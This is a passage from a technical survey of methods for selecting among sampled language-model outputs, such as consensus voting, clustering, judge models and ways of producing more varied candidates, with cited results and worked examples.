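| Average similarity, BERTScore | +1.5 | +0.08 |
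| Average similarity, ROUGE-1 | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| Average similarity, text embeddings | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| Longest candidate | −3.5 | −0.04 |

The figures are changes from a greedy response, averaged over the five models. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for length. BERTScore compares words in context. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, so texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

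Comparing candidates with one another beat best-of-N with every judge that Wu and colleagues tested. With Llama-3-70B as judge, the gain on MT-Bench was 0.41 for comparing candidates and 0.06 for best-of-N. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges may rate more accurately when they have a reference answer, even an imperfect one, and that averaging 29 ratings smooths out a judge's individual mistakes. Having the judge rate each candidate 29 times without a reference would help separate these two explanations, but they leave that to later work.

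The first row is also weak evidence that agreement itself indicates quality, because a judge with a rubric can reward good writing as well as similarity. The ROUGE row is a cleaner test because ROUGE only counts shared words and has no access to the prompt. Selecting answers this way still gained 1.3 points over a greedy response, so GPT-4o rated typical answers slightly higher than greedy ones.

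The judge-based rule improved writing most, including creative writing, with smaller gains in mathematics and coding. The gains levelled off at around 20 candidates. The rule needs a judge call for each ordered pair of candidates, so 30 candidates require 870 calls, compared with 30 for best-of-30.

### Word overlap and clusters

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) measures shared wording instead of using a judge, which avoids the judge's computation. For each pair of candidates, a program lists the distinct words, two-word sequences and three-word sequences in each text. For each of the three, it divides the number that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. It then adds the three ratios, so identical texts score 3.

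By this measure, "take the job" and "don't take the job" score 0.75 + 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.92. "Take the job" and "accept the offer" share only the word "the" and score 0.20. Opposite advice therefore scores far higher than the same advice in other words. Longer answers provide more text to compare, but Choi and Li acknowledge that the method can reject a good answer for its unusual phrasing.

ModeX then uses spectral clustering to look for a natural split of the candidates into two groups. It treats the candidates as points in a graph, with their similarities as the strengths of the links, and assigns each candidate i a number fᵢ to minimise the sum, over all pairs, of Aᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)², where Aᵢⱼ is the pair's similarity. Strongly linked candidates therefore end up with similar numbers. The numbers must add up to zero and their squares to one, which rules out giving every candidate the same number.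 Candidates with numbers at zero or above form one group, and those with negative numbers form the other.

Next, the program calculates the cut's conductance to decide whether to make the cut. The conductance is the total strength of the links that cross the cut, divided by the total link strength of the members of the more weakly linked group. If it is below 0.8, the program keeps the larger group and tries to cut again. Once it stops cutting, it returns the candidate with the highest total similarity to the rest of its group.

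The threshold of 0.8 is so loose that the program can keep cutting a pool that contains no real groups. If sixteen candidates are all equally similar, an even split has a conductance of 8/15, or about 0.53, which is well below the threshold.

Choi and Li tested ModeX with 16 samples from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. A faster version, ModeX-Lite, drops unrepresentative drafts after every 100 tokens.

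| Selection rule | News summaries (ROUGE-1) | Programs passing tests | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average response) | 33.0 | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| LLM judge | 32.7 | 65.2% | 74.7% |
| ModeX | 34.3 | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| ModeX-Lite | 35.8 | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Reward model | 33.5 | – | 82.0% |

The ModeX paper has "open-ended" generation in its title, but it tests the method only on summaries, code and mathematics. Summaries are the closest of these to open-ended text, and their metric, ROUGE, suits ModeX because it rewards words shared with a reference, while ModeX picks the candidate that shares the most words with the others. In mathematics, where the grade depends only on the final answer, the reward model did better than ModeX.

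In mathematics and on all four summary metrics, the paper reports the same scores, to two decimal places, for ModeX and a much simpler rule, which picks the candidate the model found most predictable. Two different rules would rarely match this closely, so the figures may contain a copying error. With a Llama model, the simpler rule did worse than ModeX on summaries and mathematics and slightly better on code.

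### Combining what the candidates share

If every candidate leaves something out, a method that returns one of them whole will also give an incomplete answer. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with five summaries of a news story about tennis player Andy Murray's wedding. Some give the town, some say where the couple met and some mention the engagement, but none covers everything in the reference summary.

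Fine-grained self-consistency puts the candidates in one prompt and has the model extract what most of them agree on, then write a new answer from it. Before this, an optional filtering step keeps the candidates with the highest average word overlap with the rest. An optional merging step groups near-duplicates and keeps one from each group, which shortens the prompt.

With five candidates from GPT-3.5, the method produced correct programs for 74.5% of the HumanEval coding problems, compared with 69.8% for a random candidate and 70.5% for the candidate chosen by universal self-consistency. On news summaries, ROUGE-1 rose only from 37.3 to 38.6, but when GPT-4 compared the methods, it scored the combined summary highest in 54.0% of cases and the one chosen by universal self-consistency highest in 26.5%. The gains were less consistent in mathematics. On MATH, GPT-3.5 scored 39.5% with the combined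 answers and 41.9% with a plain vote, while GPT-4 scored 56.0% with the combined answers and 55.5% with the vote.

Wang and colleagues also looked at the coding problems where exactly one of the five candidates was correct. Choosing at random finds it 20% of the time, but universal self-consistency and a word-overlap rule each found it only 13.9%. When most candidates are wrong, choosing by consensus tends to favor a wrong one.

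Combining the parts that candidates share suits summaries, because a fact that several candidates mention probably matters. But five stories written from the same prompt may share little beyond the premise and a few stock phrases, so a story built from those shared parts would probably be more conventional than any of the five.

### A test on open-ended requests

Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tested voting directly on advice, explanations and creative writing. Of their 250 prompts, 120 are open-ended brainstorming, creative-writing and general questions from Dolly-15k, a public collection. Another 80 ask for long prose answers, and 76 of those come from TruthfulQA. The last 50 are mathematics problems with exact answers, which they included to confirm that voting works on tasks where it is expected to.

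Three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to follow instructions, wrote 64 answers to each prompt at temperature 1. A program turned each answer into an embedding and grouped answers with similar embeddings, separating the groups at the largest gap in similarity. It then returned the most central answer of the largest group. For mathematics, it grouped only the final answers and returned the most common one. GPT-4o-mini scored the chosen prose from 1 to 10.

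| Model | Open-ended: one sample → vote | Long answers: one sample → vote | Mathematics: one sample → vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.62 → 7.91 | 6.36 → 6.56 | 59% → 74% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.83 → 8.12 | 5.79 → 5.92 | 23% → 52% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.92 → 8.10 | 6.21 → 6.54 | 19% → 29% |

Voting raised scores by 10 to 29 points in mathematics and by at most 0.30 points out of 10 on open-ended text. These averages over two runs slightly overstate the gains because they use whichever number of samples, from 1 to 64, scored best. In the main Qwen run, voting over all 64 samples gained 0.24 points on open-ended text (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.44). The interval included zero with fewer samples, and on long answers it included zero for any number of samples. On a larger set of 200 mathematics problems, voting over 32 samples raised accuracy from 59% to 67.5%.

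Universal self-consistency peaked earlier. It relies on the model to judge its own samples, which a model this small does poorly. On open-ended prompts it gained 0.33 with eight samples, but nothing measurable with 32 or 64. It never helped in mathematics, where with 16 samples it scored 12 points lower than a single answer.

Ahmed and Elafifi attribute the flat result to how similar the samples were. When asked "Should I buy a horse?", Qwen opened all 64 answers the same way and varied only the factors it listed. Across the open-ended prompts, the largest group held a median of 97% of the answers. Skipping the grouping and returning the most central of all 64 answers worked just as well, as expected when nearly all the answers fall into one group.

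The same model before instruction tuning, known as the base model, had a median share of 38%. A 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model had a share of 100% on 20 prompts, so greater size did not restore variety there. The 97% and 38% may not be directly comparable. The paper reports that both come from eight samples per prompt, but eight samples can only give shares in eighths, and 97% is not one of them. It fits 62 of 64. On a separate set of 40 prompts, the shares were 100% for the tuned model and 75% for the base model, a smaller difference in the same direction. The collapse in variety is still well supported, since the tuned model's median was also 100% when measured with a fixed similarity threshold.

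Raising the temperature brought back some variety but made the answers worse. At 1.5, a single answer scored 0.81 lower than at the default of 1. Voting raised the score by only 0.17, leaving it 0.64 below a single default sample, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.93 below. Voting over the base model's more varied answers raised their score from 5.53 to 6.20, still well below the tuned model's 7.75 for a single answer. The base model wrote without the usual chat format, which may have lowered its score.

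GPT-4o-mini is a reasonable grader here, though not a precise one. The two authors scored 100 answers without seeing its scores, and their average ranking correlated with its ranking at 0.79, slightly above their agreement with each other. However, those 100 answers covered the full range of quality, while most of the open-ended answers are close together near the top, where ranking is harder.

The study covers only small models, one source of open-ended prompts and one way of adding variety, and it traces the collapse only in the Qwen models. Its embeddings may also mix form with content. Sixty answers about whether to buy a horse could follow the same template but disagree, and the program would still count them as one group. Ahmed and Elafifi therefore treat their shares as an upper bound on how alike the content is.

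Answers that form one tight group may also differ in quality. The study graded only the answers that some rule had selected, so its results don't show how much better the best of the 64 would have been. Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that differences in quality remained in pools like these. Their candidates, sampled at a temperature of 0.3, were probably at least as similar, yet a judge still found better ones, while selection by embeddings lowered the AlpacaEval win rate. These results suggest that embeddings miss small differences between similar texts. When the samples collapse into one group, voting therefore can't choose among them, but a scorer that detects small differences may still find a better answer.

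### Shared errors

Voting on facts across drafts can select the right answer when the drafts make different mistakes, but not when most of them repeat the same one, such as a wrong date for a treaty.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. They looked for consistent errors, where a model gave the same wrong answer in its greedy response and in all 15 random samples. Larger models made far fewer scattered errors, where the answers varied, but they made as many consistent errors or slightly more. In one typical test, a detector that relied on disagreement between samples ranked a correct answer above a scattered error 88% of the time, but above a consistent error only 46% of the time, which is no better than chance.

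Reasoning before answering makes errors agree more often, according to Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can run with or without a reasoning phase on the same weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

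Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number of them that give answer a. If three of five wrong answers say 12 and two say 15, then C = (6 + 2)/20 = 0.4. Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks of mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The median rise was 0.13. On MATH problems, the larger model's C rose from 0.30 to 0.49.

The total damage was small, because reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. On the MATH problems, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether reasoning was on or off. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which a model seemed more confident. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain vote.

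High agreement can therefore be a poor guide to correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was always positive but never above 0.59. On the science questions, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini was about as accurate, but its samples agreed less, so agreement among them was a better indicator of correctness.

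Voting across different models can help if their mistakes differ. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a fully consistent error. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) models the general case, in which consensus becomes more accurate as the models' errors become less correlated. Suppose three models each err 20% of the time, independently, with wrong answers spread evenly over ten values. All three agree on the same wrong answer about once in 12,500 questions. If they share a misconception that covers 5% of the questions, this happens about once in 20 questions. The paper calls the chance of such unanimous mistakes the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect them.

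In specialised subjects, models can share many of the same errors, which voting can't correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The 87% is inflated because multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, and a user would need to know in advance which model was best to get 90.5%. Even so, the vote was wrong often enough that its answers still needed checking against the law.

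These tests all use short answers that a program can mark. There is less evidence about long answers. Universal self-consistency improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA in 2023, while Ahmed and Elafifi found no clear effect on a set of mostly TruthfulQA questions. With 32 samples, their interval runs from a loss of 0.26 to a gain of 0.60, so the two results are compatible.

### Minority answers and unusual stories

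Voting fails when the samples share an error, but it discards minority answers by design. Users usually want this when they ask for a date or a dose. On a question where reasonable people differ, however, voting returns the majority view every time, and the user can't tell from the answer that there was another. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that consensus selection can be expected to have this effect on varied samples, though their own samples were too similar for it to matter much.

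This hurts fiction more. Suppose nine of ten stories about a lighthouse end with a rescue, and the tenth is a series of complaints from the keeper's landlord. By most measures the tenth has the lowest average similarity, so it is rejected whether it is brilliant or incoherent. Average similarity can filter out broken drafts because they tend to differ from the rest, but it can filter out original drafts for the same reason.

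Humour gives some indirect evidence. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of reward, including universal self-consistency, which rewards the consensus answer. This reward improved the model by 1.5 points at reading people's intentions and 2.0 points at judging sentiment, but made it 3.3 points worse at recognising humour and 3.4 points worse on a test of handling preferences. The humour result fits the idea that the obvious reading of a joke is often wrong. However, the study used consensus for training and tested understanding rather than writing, so selection among finished jokes might behave differently.

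*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) offers a partial remedy. Replies can differ in kind as well as wording. If a friend says they failed an exam, one good reply asks what happened, another offers sympathy and a third suggests a resit. Averaging over all the replies favours the kind the model produces most often. The paper instead looks for the best reply of each kind, so a question is compared only with other questions. However, it takes the kind of reply as given, so something other than agreement still has to determine whether to ask a question or offer sympathy.

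## Producing candidates that differ

Even a scorer that can recognise a brilliant, unusual story can't select one unless the model has generated it. When the scorer picks the best of ten candidates, the expected gain over the average candidate is 1.54 times the standard deviation of their quality times the scorer's correlation with quality. If a model's stories have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a ten-point scale and the correlation is 0.3, the gain is 0.23 points. Doubling the standard deviation adds another 0.23 points, so a method that does this is worthwhile only if it lowers average quality by less than 0.23. With a perfect scorer, that limit rises to 0.77. It therefore makes sense to give up less average quality for variety when the scorer is weaker.

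Candidates can differ in wording and still have nearly the same content. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows three stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. One mentions a favourite mug, another a note on the fridge and the third a half-read book. A selector could pick the best-written version, but a reader who wanted a different premise would gain nothing from the search.

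Ordinary samples still differ enough for selection to help somewhat. In *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*, Gupta and Srikumar (2025) sampled up to 100 answers at temperature 0.8 to open-ended prompts in nine languages. A small reward model picked one answer to each prompt, and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared it with a single sample, with no human readers checking its verdicts. For all six models, the picked answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by more than 20 percentage points, and most of the gain came within about 25 samples.

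### Measuring variety

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Counts words or phrases that candidates share | Treats paraphrases of one idea as different |
| Embedding distance | Subtracts the average cosine similarity of the candidates' embeddings from 1 | Rates different ideas as similar when they answer the same prompt |
| Effective number | Takes the exponential of the entropy, so three equally common ideas give 3 | Inherits any errors in the labels or embeddings behind it |
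| Distinct answers | Counts groups of answers that would be interchangeable to a user | Ignores quality |

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two texts' embeddings. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

The last measure comes from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), which counts two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as one. The team labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100.

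That error rate compounds because the program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. If each comparison had an independent 20% chance of wrongly matching different answers, a new idea compared with five groups would count as new only about a third of the time.

*NoveltyBench* also combines variety with quality. It imagines a user who asks for another answer with probability p after each one:

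utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σᵢ pⁱ⁻¹ · newᵢ · uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is a reward model's score for answer i, and newᵢ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.8, ten copies of an answer that scores 8 have a utility of 1.8. If the first three answers differ, the rest repeat them, and all score 8, the utility is 4.4. A search that returns only one answer would return one that scores 8 from either pool. The formula suits a user who reads several answers, but it can overstate how much variety helps best-of-N.

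On the benchmark's prompts, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers in ten samples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's because many of its answers were poor. All three models are from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the best models now.

### How similar the samples are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence of sameness in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, reporting 25 of the models in detail. They used temperature 1 and top-p sampling at 0.9, which draws from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%.

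When a model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average cosine similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt pairs. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average.

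For comparison, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, 0.1 to 0.2, which is a very easy baseline to exceed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses the original answers to measure the similarity of pairs that addressed the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Under one sampling method in the original study, 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8. The repetition is therefore real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

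Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the paper's most famous example, in which metaphors about time seemed to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. They had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Of the original answers they obtained, 90.2% used a river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used many rarer images. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried with newer models.

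They point out that nobody has measured how varied human answers to these prompts would be, and that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. This matters for the claim that AI narrows human culture, but much less for search. If nine in ten candidates compare time to a river, the selector is mostly choosing among versions of that comparison, regardless of what people would have written.

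### Why training narrows the answers

After a base model learns to predict text, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation makes answers that people preferred more likely. This second step may use a reward model or, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the model directly on pairs of answers that people compared.

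Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the embedding diversity of a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model's poem continuations at each of these stages. It fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, roughly halving each time. Some of the base model's variety may have been incoherence, which is not worth recovering.

Fine-tuning does not have to reduce the variety of a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be either less or more varied than the texts they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can reduce the mismatch in both cases. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked 13 models from the Olmo 3 family and found that the same training method had different effects depending on the data used earlier. The conversation format may also reduce variety.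 *The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, found that the role markers and other special tokens in chat templates restrict a model's output, even at high temperature.

Evidence against preference optimisation is more consistent. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites several studies in which it reduced variety relative to the base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of this to *typicality bias*, people's liking for familiar text. They model the reward for answer y to prompt x as

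r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

plus noise. Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and α measures the raters' preference for typical text. Preference training usually maximises reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is proportional to π_ref × exp(r/β). Substituting the reward gives

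π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, and only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the base model chooses among three equally good premises with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%. With γ = 3, the trained model chooses them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. The first premise becomes dominant because raters slightly prefer the familiar, although nobody judged it to be better.

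To estimate α, the team used 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. This supports the theory, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear explanation may be both more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one, and this method would count that as bias. Typicality bias in preference data also can't explain the large drop that came before DPO.

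If the theory is right, a reward model trained on the same preferences would also tend to pick the most familiar story from a varied pool, reducing the benefit of generating one.

### Temperature and min-p

Raising the temperature takes no extra compute, but it makes bad tokens more likely along with good ones. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles. First, the model puts most of its probability on a few good next tokens and spreads the rest over a long tail of good and bad ones, so flattening the distribution moves probability to both. Second, some bad tokens rank above good ones, so no cutoff can remove all the bad tokens without also removing some good ones.

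These losses compound. If a safe cutoff keeps 90% of the acceptable continuations at each of 50 branching points, the model can still produce only about 0.5% of the acceptable texts.

*Min-p* sampling, one such cutoff, keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With the fraction at 0.1 and a top token at 50%, it keeps every token with a probability of at least 5%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tuned the temperature and cutoff of several methods and compared the highest diversity each reached with at least 80% of outputs valid. Embedding diversity was 0.25 with no cutoff, 0.29 with min-p and 0.33 with top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. An ideal filter, given the set of valid tokens, reached 0.40, although it acted only on the first two tokens. The scores varied a lot between prompts, with standard deviations above 0.1.

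This comparison did control for one kind of quality, validity, but a valid text only had to be grammatical and sensible, so a dull story could easily pass. A language model judged validity, and the researchers checked its judgments against human ones.

Other results for min-p are no better. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 81% of pairs of responses exceeded 0.7 similarity under min-p at temperature 2. Schaeffer and colleagues note that a reanalysis of the human ratings collected by min-p's developers showed that min-p had no advantage in quality, diversity or the balance between them. High temperature also lowered scores in Ahmed and Elafifi's voting study.

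### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized sampling* is a prompt that asks a model for several responses, such as five stories, each with its probability. The prompt can also ask for unlikely responses, such as stories with probabilities below 0.10. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that asking for one joke produces the model's most typical joke, while asking for a distribution produces something closer to the range of jokes the base model learned.

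They compared it with a direct request and with a plain request for a list, using 30 outputs per prompt from each method. By embedding distance, verbalized sampling was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting on creative writing. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs from 1, very similar, to 4, very dissimilar:

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
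| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the list accounted for nearly all the improvement. For stories, the list alone did almost nothing and the probabilities made the difference.

These people rated only variety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality of the creative writing. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, though less for larger models. Versions that had the model reason first or continue over several turns raised quality in the larger models. On 40 factual questions with many right answers, such as naming a US state, the program could check the answers against a list, and nearly all were correct with every method.

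*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found less benefit from asking for probabilities over asking for all the answers in an ordinary list. On simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers when asked for 100 in an ordinary list and 87.2% when asked for probabilities too. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively. Both prompts are worth trying, because these results don't cover stories, where the human ratings favoured probabilities.

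The method takes little extra compute, since the model writes the same number of stories in fewer calls. But quality falls if one call asks for too many, and five complete stories in one response may be shorter than five written separately. Asking for premises instead of complete stories avoids most of that problem.

### Changing the prompt or the plan

Varying the prompt can help even when each version is no better than the original. Suppose a model solves the first of two puzzles 40% of the time with prompt A and never solves the second, while prompt B gives the opposite results. Ten samples with prompt A will almost always include a solution to the first puzzle but never one to the second, so they cover about 50% of the puzzles. With five samples from each prompt, each puzzle has a 92% chance of being solved at least once.

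Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove a general version of this result, provided that the added material varies the chance of success without making the answers much worse. When they tested it with GPT-4o-mini on a set of programming problems, adding different problem-solving instructions raised coverage with 100 samples from 82.1% to 89.9%. Assigning the model different roles raised it only to 82.6%, and adding irrelevant text lowered it slightly.

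The team also varied how closely the added material related to the question. Ideas about the question helped most. Unrelated ideas, such as recipe suggestions added to a maths problem, and word-for-word repetition of the question did not help. These experiments measured success with tests and answer keys, so the results are firm for mathematics and code but only suggestive for fiction. For a story, a relevant idea would be a premise, a narrator or a conflict.

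Simply asking for originality has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor on 15 models and 12 topics. The strongest, which addressed the model as a poet known for startling imagery, nearly tripled one measure of how many dimensions the pooled embeddings occupied, from 43.7 to 120.2. But when a language model labelled the ideas, their effective number rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The labeller also couldn't classify many of the new answers, so the count is less reliable. Nobody tested the quality of the new answers, and some rewordings tripled their typical length.

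### Pooling models and steering them apart

Candidates from several models should differ more than candidates from one, but *Artificial Hivemind* found similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between models, which limits the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* trains a router to choose a model for each request, because the most varied model depends on the prompt. Pooling also means paying for and maintaining several models. A model that writes much worse than the others increases the spread of quality mainly by adding stories that the selector should reject. Neither study shows whether the best stories in a pool are better than the best from a single model.

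Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling*, steer parallel candidates apart while the model writes them. A language model processes text through many layers, each producing a list of numbers. Their method, ESamp, trains a small network during generation to predict the last layer's numbers from the first layer's. It predicts well when the current passage resembles what the candidates have already written, and badly when the passage is new. The program converts the prediction into a raw number for each possible next token and adjusts the model's own:

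new = original + β × (original − predicted)

With β at its default of 0.25, a token's number rises from 2 to 2.25 if the prediction was 1, and falls to 1.75 if the prediction was 3. All candidates share the small network, so once one candidate has explored a pattern, the others become less likely to repeat it.

The method works well in reasoning, where on some tests OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached roughly the same coverage with 8 samples as it did with 64 from other sampling methods. The effect on stories was small. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 continuations of each story opening, their average similarity fell from 0.58 to 0.57. The Vendi score, which uses embeddings to estimate the effective number of distinct continuations, rose from 1.62 to 1.67. Min-p scored 1.56, lower than ordinary sampling.

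Zeng and colleagues report that quality improved too, but they measured it by perplexity under a small Qwen model, and predictable text scores well on that measure whether or not anyone would enjoy it. ESamp slows generation by less than 5%, but it needs access to the model's internal numbers, so it won't work through an ordinary commercial API.

### A procedure for a short story

For a short story, it makes sense to vary the premise, because a one-sentence change there affects everything that follows. None of these studies tests the whole sequence below, so the last step is the most important.

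1. **Draft the premises.** Ask for about 30 premises of one or two sentences, five per call, and show the model the earlier ones each time. Try the request with and without probabilities. At 40 words each, the premises take about as much text as one 1,200-word story.

2. **Remove near-duplicates.** For each pair, ask whether a reader who had seen one would gain from seeing the other. An embedding threshold of 0.8 would discard some different ideas and keep some repeated ones. A list this short is also quick to check by hand.

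3. **Write the stories.** Keep perhaps eight premises and write each one out separately at the model's normal temperature, with the same length limit. Write eight stories from the original prompt as well, for comparison.

4. **Check the spread of quality.** Have two people score every story without seeing each other's scores or knowing which pool it came from. The covariance between their scores estimates how much the stories differ in quality that both readers can see. If it is near zero, those readers share no view of which stories are better, and a selector trained to match them would have little to find.

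Suppose one reader's scores for the varied stories have a variance of 1.0 and the covariance between readers is 0.4. With eight candidates the factor is 1.42 instead of 1.54, so a selector as accurate as one reader would gain about 1.42 × 0.4/1.0 = 0.57 points. If the stories from the original prompt have a variance of 0.7 and a covariance of 0.1, selecting among them would gain about 0.17 points. But if the varied stories average 0.3 points lower before selection, their advantage after selection is only 0.10 points. Estimates from eight stories are very rough, so the check should cover at least twenty prompts before anyone pays to run a selector on every request.

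## Selecting with a judge model

When a pool contains stories of different quality, an LLM judge can help find the good ones. The judge may be the same model that wrote the stories, because recognising a good text can be easier than writing one.

### Why judging can be easier than writing

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) define the *generation-verification gap* as the average quality of the answer a model picks from N of its own candidates, minus the average quality of a single answer from the same model. They argue informally that we should expect a gap because ranking a few existing texts is easier than finding a good and original one among a vast number of possible texts.

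In an experiment on fiction, two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote N stories per prompt. Each model compared every pair of its own stories and kept the one that won most often. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then compared the kept story with five others for the same prompt. The kept stories won more than half of these comparisons even when N was 2. Their win rate rose with N, and the larger model gained more at every N. Because GPT-5.2 was the only judge of quality, the result shows only that the small models' choices agree with a much stronger model's more often than expected by chance.

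With two candidates, the gap is a product:

gap = μ × ν

Here μ is the average difference in quality between two candidates, and ν is the judge's chance of picking the better one, weighted by the size of the difference, minus one half. If two stories differ by 1 point on average and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, regardless of the size of the difference, the gap is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 points. With a perfect judge, it would be 0.5 points. The gap is zero if the stories are equally good or the judge picks at random. If the judge tends to prefer the worse story, selection lowers quality.

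Motwani and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on health answers instead of running this selection test on them. During training, a frozen copy of the original model compared its responses on 13 criteria, such as factual correctness. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, rose by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for training on absolute scores against a fixed rubric. The team also proves that a small, idealised training step on a judge's win rates improves quality in proportion to the two-candidate gap, so the improvement suggests that the gap exists for health answers too. But a slight edge in judging can accumulate over hundreds of training steps, so a user can't infer from the 14.6% how much one round of selection would help.

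### Formats and what they cost

A program can query a judge model in several ways. The table shows how much story text the judge has to read with each method to choose among 16 stories of 1,200 words each.

| Format | Judge calls | Words read | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ratings | 16 | 19,200 | Candidates arrive one at a time, or the criteria apply to one text alone |
| All pairs, one order | 120 | 288,000 | The stories are close and the budget is large |
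| All pairs, both orders | 240 | 576,000 | As above, with a judge that favours one position |
| Knockout, one order | 15 | 36,000 | Only the winner matters |
| Knockout, both orders | 30 | 72,000 | As above, with a judge that favours one position |
| One-pass choice from a list | 1 | 19,200 | The pool is small and the texts are short |
| Rubric with 8 criteria, one call each | 128 | 153,600 | The request has separate requirements |

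Single ratings let a program stop as soon as a candidate scores high enough, but a general-purpose judge may barely distinguish the candidates. In *When Life Gives You Samples*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) had an LLM judge rate responses separately. It gave them all similarly high scores, so the team kept single ratings only for a reward model.

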